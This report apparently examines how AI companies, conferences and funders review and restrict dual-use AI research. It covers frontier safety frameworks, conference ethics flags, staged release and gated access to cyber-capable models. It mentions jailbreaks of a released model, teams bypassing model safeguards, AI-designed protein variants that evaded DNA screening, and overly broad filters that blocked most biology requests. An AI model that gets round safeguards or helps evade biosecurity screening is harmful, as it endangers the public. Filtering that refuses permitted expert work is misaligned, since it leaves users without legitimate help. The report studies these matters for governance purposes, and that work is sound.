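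In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend content on services like YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. According to Reuters, as quoted by Hasnain in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, the draft raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation and unfair results, and lead to political polarisation. The published version instead said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

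Readers of the published paper would therefore have learned less about its possible harms than the authors knew. Impact statements and case reports depend on researchers being willing to describe harm, and this kind of editing makes them less reliable as evidence.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story, which was based on internal documents and interviews with employees. The story followed a public dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead its research on AI ethics. She had left earlier that month after the company told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google also said the paper had not met its standards, partly because it left out research on how to reduce the harms it described. That can be a legitimate criticism, but one would also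 expect it from a company that was about to build its products on large language models.

Safety, commercial and publicity motives for delaying a paper are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision. If a researcher found a way to make a company's chatbot give dangerous advice about poisons, a safety reviewer would want to delay the paper until engineers had fixed the flaw. A commercial reviewer would want to delay it because it reveals how the safeguards work, and a press officer because it would bring bad publicity. Once the flaw is fixed, the safety reason for delay is gone, but the press officer may still not want the paper published. To show that it restricts papers for safety, a company could record a reason and an end date for each delay and leave the press office out of the decision.

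### Who can refuse at other companies

Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they review their most capable models in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The table summarises the arrangements the companies had published by 2025 and includes the Google forums for comparison.

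| Company | Who reviews | At what stage | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; Launch Review forum | Research and projects; model release | The council advises; the forum approves releases |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses; specialists for frontier models | Before a sensitive use goes ahead; before deployment of a frontier model | Senior executives or their delegates |
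| Meta | Employees, with outside experts where needed | Development and release of frontier models | Senior managers |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Before release; also during development at the highest threshold | Company leaders; a board committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Employees, under a Responsible Scaling Officer | As a model approaches a capability threshold, and before release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

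At all five companies, employees make the first decision. OpenAI's board committee, chaired by a university professor, is the closest thing to an outsider with the power to say no. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and got assessments from several independent testers, including Apollo Research. These outside groups could report problems, but Google decided whether the model was safe to deploy.

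The frameworks cover only some of the decisions companies make. Microsoft's restrictions on data from its study of AI-designed proteins, for instance, applied to research rather than to a frontier model.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics review without a veto does little to prevent harmful use. The paper is about the military use of AI, but two of its reasons apply more widely. When many people share responsibility for a project, each can say that someone else should have stopped it. A written review can also make everyone feel that they have dealt with a problem when they have only described it, which the paper calls "ethics laundering".

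They illustrate the argument with a small mathematical model, in which the share of harm that a review prevents is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

harm prevented = thoroughness of the review × enforceability × restraint

Enforceability falls as more people share the responsibility. If *n* people share it and each coordinates with the next with probability α, enforceability is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or 0.13 for the default values of six people and α = 0.95. Restraint depends on competition, because each company gains by being less restrained than its rivals. With the default values, they all settle at a restraint of 0.15. Even a perfectly thorough review then prevents only about 2% of the harm (1 × 0.13 × 0.15).

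A binding veto changes the result because the model sets enforceability to 1 and uses the rule to determine the level of restraint, so the benefit of a veto is an assumption, not a finding. If the veto belongs to executives who face the same competition as before, enforceability rises to 1 but restraint stays at 0.15, and the review prevents 15% of the harm. In this model, a veto provides most of its benefit only when competitive pressure doesn't keep its holder from using it.

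Sahoo and colleagues want the veto to apply to the transfer and deployment of research, but not to inquiry or publication. They would limit it to triggers fixed in advance and require collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. These limits would partly answer the objection that a single pessimistic reviewer could block good work. A veto limited in this way would not help with a published method, because anyone could copy it without a transfer that reviewers could block.

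### How capability thresholds work

A frontier framework bases decisions on thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. Google defines these as levels at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. It has set them for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and, more recently, harmful manipulation, in which a model systematically changes people's beliefs or behaviour in conversation.

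The process has four steps. First, the company describes a harm and the ability a model would need to contribute to it. It then tests new models for that ability, usually at intervals so that it gets some warning. If a model has the ability, or comes close enough that the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection of its weights against theft. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon's trial with imaginary attack plans followed this process. Google published a report on how it applied the process to Gemini 3 and why it judged the model safe to release.

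Published thresholds make it harder for a company to change its mind under pressure, because anyone can compare what it did with what it had promised. They also replace the question of whether a model is dangerous with narrower questions that can be tested. The weak points are the choice of threshold and the quality of the test. The trials with beginners showed that results on a written test can differ greatly from results at a laboratory bench.

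Most of the commitments concern release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and only a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Under Meta's similar framework of February 2025, the company would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. In September 2025 DeepMind extended its reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

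A company can run a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and can use it to build the next one. During that time, employees may misuse the model or someone may steal it. A framework that applied only at release would not cover any of these uses or risks.

Even the commitments on development apply only to a model that exists or is in training, and they depend on what it can do, so they do not amount to a review of research. A new method has no capability score, so LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and that people later used for sexual deepfakes, would not have reached any threshold. Neither would a better algorithm for recognising faces. The computer worm ran on a model well below the frontier. For work like this, a company has to rely on something like DeepMind's council or on the team's judgement.

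### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, came closest to setting a binding limit on research. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published plans and regular reports about risk.

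Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on and took the lead. This is a version of the claim that someone else will do it anyway, and depends on the same premises. It is strong if rivals are a few months behind and have worse safeguards, but weaker if a pause would prompt others to slow down or give governments a reason to act. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to stop is valuable mainly when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic gave up its commitment as competition grew more intense.

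Anthropic still restricts some models despite dropping the promise. It has limited the full version of its Mythos models to a small group of trusted partners because the models can find flaws in software. But the company makes these decisions case by case, and with a promise, outsiders would have known in advance what to expect.

The government may restrict a model even after the company has approved its release. Sherwood News reports that in June 2026, Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with Mythos 5 as the restricted version, when the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. The company said officials had given it "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, a way to get around a model's restrictions. According to the Wall Street Journal, researchers at Amazon, a major investor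 in Anthropic, had evaded some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic played down the problem and said the technique could also affect other companies' models. Its reviewers may have missed the technique, or they may have known such techniques were possible and judged the risk acceptable. Anyone judging the quality of the review would need to know which. The government offered few details, so the public could not judge its decision either.

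### What no company publishes

None of the five companies publishes how many research projects its reviewers examined, changed or refused, how long the reviews took, or how often managers overruled the reviewers. Stanford, by contrast, reported how many proposals its panel reviewed, sent back and supported.

Companies publish some figures on how much reviewing they do. Google reports that one of its teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists tried to misuse its models and products, but it does not report how many of these exercises delayed a launch. In 2024 Microsoft reported that its reviewers had received over 900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019. It has described a few refusals, such as its decision not to sell face recognition to a police force in California, but it has not said how many there were in total. Most of these cases concern products and customers, so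 readers would learn little about the review of research even if they knew the total.

A count of refusals would be ambiguous on its own. Zero could mean that reviewers approve everything or that researchers drop bad ideas before anyone has to refuse them, while a high number could reflect strict reviewers or reckless proposals. The count would be more useful if companies also published the number of projects reviewed and whether each refusal was for safety, commercial secrecy, legal or reputational reasons. Publishing this information would reveal nothing hazardous and few trade secrets.

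It would also help to know whether past judgements were right. DeepMind could ask its 30 experts to re-examine AlphaFold and how people have used it since 2021. Companies have the records to do this, including the predictions reviewers made before they knew the outcome.

Until AI companies publish such records, outsiders depend on employees, who may not be free to talk. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (November 2026) reported that DeepMind staff were protesting against contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires. The researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with the clauses at the London laboratory. Even if Google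 doesn't enforce the clauses now, an employee who has signed one and wants to describe a bad review decision has to trust that it won't start.

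## Review at publication: what conference records show

Conferences publish far more about their reviews than AI companies do. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, posts the reviews of papers it rejected as well as those it accepted, so outsiders can see what happened to a project after a reviewer objected to it on ethical grounds. In most of the cases researchers have traced, the authors changed either nothing relevant or only the wording.

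### How an ethics flag works

Several anonymous reviewers read each paper and judge its technical quality. A reviewer with ethical concerns can also tick a box called the ethics flag. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the form from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Reviewers who flag a paper explain their concern and choose the kind of expert who should look at it. The options include fairness, privacy and security, research practice (such as IRB approval), plagiarism, and "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact". Misuse falls mainly under the last option, so a count of all ethics flags can also include concerns unrelated to dual use.

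At NeurIPS, a separate group of ethics reviewers then examines the flagged papers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. They decide whether the concern is valid, look for others and suggest ways to reduce the risk, though NeurIPS tells them that a paper does not have to resolve the issue completely. The authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs may do so in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook.

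Conferences on language technology share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, whose ethics chairs look at each flag before a full ethics review starts. The service's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags burden the process and might delay valuable research. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition keeps ethics reviewing manageable, but it excludes any risk that the whole field takes for granted, which is how much of computer vision seems to treat surveillance.

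Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reviews it. In 2021, NeurIPS gave some papers to two separate committees as an experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. If the committees had flagged papers at random, at the rate of about 4% that NeurIPS recorded in the next two years, they would have agreed on about one. They agreed more often than that, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

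Many flags also do not lead to a confirmed ethical issue. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions. NeurIPS (2022) lists 31 submissions with confirmed ethical issues that year. The ethics chairs considered 25 of these serious, and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. If the two counts cover the same papers, about one flag in 15 led to a confirmed issue.

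### From impact statements to compulsory ethics sections

The current rules grew out of the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes the small ethics review that accompanied them. Ethics advisers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

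The next year, NeurIPS (2021) published ethics guidelines, and a checklist has since replaced the compulsory statement. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) notes that several other conferences were taking similar steps. One was NAACL, a language-technology conference, which accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most conditions concerned research on human subjects or whether authors had followed websites' terms when collecting data. Six of the seven met their conditions.

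NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023. The 2026 version bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. It lists the drug designers' commentary on nerve agents as further reading on dual use. Authors should also supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, but an attacker would want that information too, and the code doesn't explain how to choose when reproducibility conflicts with preventing misuse.

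Computer-security researchers have needed stricter rules because they routinely attack systems. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS) and interviewed 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call, in a single sentence, and the other three conferences had followed by 2017.

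Nine of the interviewees linked the later, stricter rules to a paper that the IEEE symposium accepted in 2021. For that paper, researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. In 2022 the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, which examine flagged papers, question the authors and make recommendations to the program chairs.

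USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025. In the first round, it rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. The figure is almost useless for judging how dangerous the research was, because it mainly reflects how many authors overlooked the instructions.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX asked authors to identify everyone their research might affect and describe the possible harms, including those they had not reduced. They also had to justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it. According to the instructions, the most ethical path is sometimes "not to do the research". The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

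The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section, but authors who saw no ethical issue could write "None". For 2027, the symposium has added a rule on dual use. Authors who develop new tools or attacks should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm.

### What authors change after a flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed flagged papers after review ended. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the submissions. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew quickly in that period.

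Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues looked for later public versions of them, because the original reviewers have no further influence over a paper once it is rejected. Authors often change the title or the list of co-authors, so the team used a computer search to find 601 likely matches, then read each pair and kept 446. In each of these pairs, they compared the part the reviewer had criticised with the same part of the new version.

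| What changed in relation to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as the data or the evaluation | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

Authors had therefore changed the research itself in 76 cases (17%). Some removed identifying information, obtained consent, added safety tests or changed who could get the data.

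The team read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why such changes were rare. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others, so the concern was probably not the main reason for the rejection.

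Three authors agreed to an interview, and none described the review as a reason to redirect their research. One said that reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". Another described review as "really about an editorial process". This author had cut a section that reviewers disliked and rewritten the introduction, but had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods almost unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". The NeurIPS experiment with two committees partly supports this comparison, at least for ethics flags.

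The 17% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of how much flags affect research. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some authors may have made their changes for other reasons. It also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes while the reviewers still had influence. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They found later versions of only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. If flags led authors to abandon 5% of the other 1,411 projects, that would be about 70 projects, nearly as many as the 76 in which the research changed.

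The team did not judge whether each flag was justified either. If most flags at ICLR are unfounded, as they seem to have been at NeurIPS, many of the authors who changed nothing were right not to. The flags also cover fairness, privacy and consent, and only four of the 25 papers the team read closely concerned harmful applications. Authors may respond differently to a warning about misuse. The study is good evidence that authors can usually ignore a flag after a rejection, but it does not establish the total effect of flags.

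### Papers on autonomous hacking agents

Happe and Cito (2026) focused on misuse in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, an audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing. All of these agents are dual use, because anyone who has one can use it on a system whose owner hasn't agreed to a test.

In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that their agent was dual use. Only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. 91% described safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Isolation prevents accidents during the research but does not protect against someone who later downloads the agent.

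Authors released their code in 39% of the papers and printed the attack prompts in another 11%. They said in only 7% that they were withholding the code or restricting access for security reasons, as the team that built the computer worm did. Nine teams bypassed the safeguards of a commercial or open AI model, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. Security researchers would expect anyone who found a similar weakness in a web browser to tell the company that makes it.

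The gap between 57% and 15% depends partly on what counts as a concrete measure. Happe and Cito excluded general security advice, and including it raises the 15% to 33%. Their count is probably too strict, because most of the agents automate well-known attacks, which ordinary precautions do protect against. Even so, 48% of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use included neither a concrete measure nor general advice. The audit covers only what the papers report, so some authors may have taken precautions they did not mention.

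Happe and Cito compared these practices with the 2026 rules of the four leading security conferences and two others, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS. Most of the papers are older than the rules, so the table shows how much authors would have had to change, not how many broke the rules.

| What the rules ask for | Conferences that required it of every paper | What the 54 papers contained |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE symposium | 37% had one |
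| An analysis of who is affected | USENIX Security | 56% named at least two groups |
| A comparison of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, NDSS, EuroS&P | 44% mentioned both; 7% weighed them and explained the decision |
| Measures to reduce harm | USENIX Security | 15% had a concrete measure against misuse |
| A discussion of dual use | None | 57% acknowledged it |

All six conferences can reject a paper that doesn't comply, but an author can satisfy most of these rules by describing a harm without reducing it. Happe and Cito therefore think the gap may persist under the new rules. Testing an agent in an isolated laboratory against known weaknesses involves no human subjects and no new flaw to report, so the rules on ethics boards and disclosure don't apply. USENIX Security requires authors to list the harms they have not reduced, but it doesn't say how much remaining harm is too much.

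Another USENIX Security rule may make misuse easier. Since 2026, authors have had to share their code and data with reviewers at submission, and anything they share must then stay public if the paper is accepted. They can ask for an exception, for instance to withhold an attack method until defences are in place. Researchers who submit a paper on a hacking agent therefore need no special justification to release the agent, but must argue for withholding it.

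### Whether review at publication comes too late

Conferences can review work that nobody else reviews. Stanford's panel covers only one institute's grants, IRBs deal only with human subjects, and many countries have no such boards. A company or independent researcher who wants to publish at a leading conference has to follow the same rules as a university team. Conference reviewers also see the finished work rather than the plan that a funder reviews.

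Conference rules may also change later projects. One researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had "thought more about ethics" for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. A former program chair argued that people who might want to act unethically have no incentive to behave better if conferences never reject anyone for it. Nishi and colleagues could not have detected this influence because they studied only papers that a reviewer had already flagged. If a researcher avoids a harmful design from the start, reviewers may never flag the paper.

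The objection to review at publication is that it happens after the experiments, when any harm to participants has already been done. The results may also be public by then. NeurIPS, USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium all let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review, so a rejection doesn't keep a dangerous method secret. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a leading security conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds. Two other interviewees dismissed this problem because they thought papers in lesser venues have little influence. That may be true for academic careers, but attackers can still use a method published in a lesser venue.

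Compulsory sections can also become a formality. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. In the audit of hacking agents, the 19 preprints discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as the 35 peer-reviewed papers. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is no evidence that peer review made authors more careful.

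Rejecting a paper can teach a research community to report future flaws to manufacturers, but it can't contain a method that is already on a public server. Conferences are therefore better placed to establish habits among researchers than to keep methods secret, though there is still little evidence that they have established such habits. Hantke and colleagues found that 22% of papers at the four leading conferences mentioned ethics in 2024, compared with almost none in the late 2000s, but these mentions don't show that the research itself changed.

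### Proposed repairs

Nishi and colleagues mainly want to stop authors from avoiding a concern by submitting to another conference. When resubmitting, authors would have to confidentially disclose earlier flags and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without telling the ordinary reviewers about the earlier review. This could make a large difference because two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper.

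Disclosure has some drawbacks. Unfounded flags would stay with papers when they are resubmitted, although the ethics reviewer could dismiss them. Disclosure would also depend on authors' honesty, except where the earlier reviews are public, as at ICLR. NeurIPS currently tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because they might learn who wrote it. The conference would therefore need a separate channel for flags.

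Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review of the research plan, which authors would have to pass before submitting a full paper. That would solve the timing problem, but the workload would be enormous. ICLR received an average of about 8,000 papers a year during the study period, while Stanford's panel had reviewed just over 160 proposals in about four years. A voluntary service would take less work but would miss the people who most need it. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had offered authors advice on ethics. It closed because few people used it, and the authors with the worst problems may not have realised they had any.

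Hantke and colleagues recommend shared rules for all the leading security conferences, outside experts on the ethics committees, and anonymised accounts of why papers failed. They also suggest that committees check a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. This would catch some overlooked problems and let a conference estimate how many its reviewers miss.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that an extra review can delay decisions and that people could abuse it. It describes the option of accepting papers conditionally after technical review and then holding the ethics review. Ethics reviewers then need to read only papers that would otherwise be accepted, and authors have the most to lose at that point by refusing the conditions. NAACL's experience with its seven papers suggests that authors usually comply. The IEEE symposium,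 however, no longer accepts papers conditionally.

Happe and Cito would change the question conferences ask authors from who could be harmed to "what concrete steps prevent [harm], and what residual harm is accepted?" Researchers who build hacking agents would give advice to defenders, report bypassed model safeguards to AI companies, and consider how better models would make their agents more dangerous. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that last risk. None of these steps requires new experiments, and authors who haven't yet released their code can still decide who should get it.

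## Tests of release restrictions: delay, gated access and withheld data

Developers can control who uses an ability, and when, through staged release and gated access. They can also leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data to try to keep the model from having the ability at all. The evidence for delay comes mainly from the history of one language model, while researchers have tested screening software and models trained on filtered data by attacking them.

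### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It therefore released only the smallest version in February, followed by the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

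OpenAI used the nine months to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. In May it published sample texts from all four versions so that others could train software to detect such text. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, either under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that returned text but didn't give them the model itself. The group at Cornell University found that each increase in model size did less to help the text fool human readers, which was a reason to worry less about the next release.

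Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code or using the model on a large scale. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believe that news coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning drew the attention of some of the people it was worried about.

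This record doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse. For most of 2019 the public had only the smaller versions, so their use is weak evidence of what people would have done with the largest. GPT-2 may also have been less useful to criminals than OpenAI had feared, because it needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model, but it could not see what skilled criminals or intelligence agencies were doing.

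Other people could also end the delay by building their own version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built one and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University built another and published it. By November, OpenAI had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had already described the method and a motivated group could repeat it.

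A leak can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the company can't have learned much about misuse from the online stage.

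Companies with leading models now usually keep the weights private and release access in stages, changing who may use the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic, for example, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a comparable model with extra filters to the public two months later. If a company finds misuse, it can return to an earlier stage, which OpenAI could not do once people had downloaded GPT-2.

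### The Paraphrase Project: repairing DNA screening before publication

Most companies that sell synthetic DNA use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. *The Paraphrase Project* lists an internal report that two Microsoft researchers wrote in October 2023 about a weakness in this check. AI programs for protein design could produce altered versions of a dangerous protein, and the screening software might not recognise the DNA that encoded them.

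The design programs were open source, so Microsoft could not solve the problem by restricting them, but it could help repair the screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team followed the example of computer security and kept the weakness confidential until a repair was in place. They worked with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and spent ten months developing tests and repairs. *Science* published the study in October 2025, nearly two years after the internal report.

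The team generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening tools, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of variants got through before the tools were repaired. Some tools did much better than others. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the repairs.

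The 97% covers only variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. This restriction is sensible because a variant that does nothing is harmless, but it makes the figure depend on how good those measures are. The figure is also an average over the tools, and a customer's order may go through only one of them. If someone generated thousands of variants, the remaining 3% would still be many sequences. However, a person placing orders wouldn't know which variants would pass, and every detected order could lead to an investigation.

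Nobody made the dangerous variants in a laboratory, so the study couldn't show how many of them would have worked. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins. According to a summary of that study in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the design programs may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that keep their function and differ enough to evade the repaired software. That is reassuring about the programs tested, but harmless proteins are an imperfect substitute for dangerous ones.

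In a 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues tested the repaired tools on much shorter pieces of DNA. Two of the four tools still detected the dangerous sequences reliably. Of the other two, one missed too many and the other flagged too many harmless sequences, though newer versions of both did better. All four look for similarities to known threats, so they would fail if future programs could design a working protein that barely resembled any of them. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does could close this gap, but no version is ready for suppliers to use.

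The team also had to decide how much of the 2025 study to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could repeat and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and lodged the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

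IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material as the risk declines, and they include a way to transfer the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

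This arrangement is close to what the US biosecurity board wanted for the bird-flu papers in 2012 but could not get. It was ready when the paper appeared, whereas the one for the AI-driven computer worm was not ready when that paper was published. The 2026 study uses the same arrangement, so researchers don't have to negotiate a new one for every paper. But a committee that checks names, employers and plans is better at keeping out strangers than at detecting a qualified scientist with a harmful aim. And although someone who passes the data on can be punished under the agreement, the data can't be recovered.

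### Restricted models with strong cyber skills

In 2026 AI companies applied gated access to whole models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first. In April it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

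Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The count is strong evidence that defenders could use the model, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the head start prevented. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. It is also unclear how many of these flaws attackers would have found in the same months if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

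Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same model with different filters. The public version, Fable 5, passed requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, while the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work as if there were no safeguards, and did not find one. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic says that preventing all such techniques is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them.

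The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have encountered them constantly, because at launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were too broad. It had chosen to release the model quickly with broad filters rather than wait for more precise ones, and it planned a separate programme for vetted biologists.

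The US government's order on foreign users came three days after the launch and led Anthropic to turn off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the suspension the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but that doing so also cuts off defenders.

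OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April it planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to more permissive models after checking their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still restricts verified users' requests that could lead to real harm. A wide programme reaches small organisations that would not be selected as partners, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in and leaves the company less time to examine each applicant.

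Anthropic made a similar change in October, replacing a single level of access with three. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
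| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer in practice because of high demand |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government helps to review each application |

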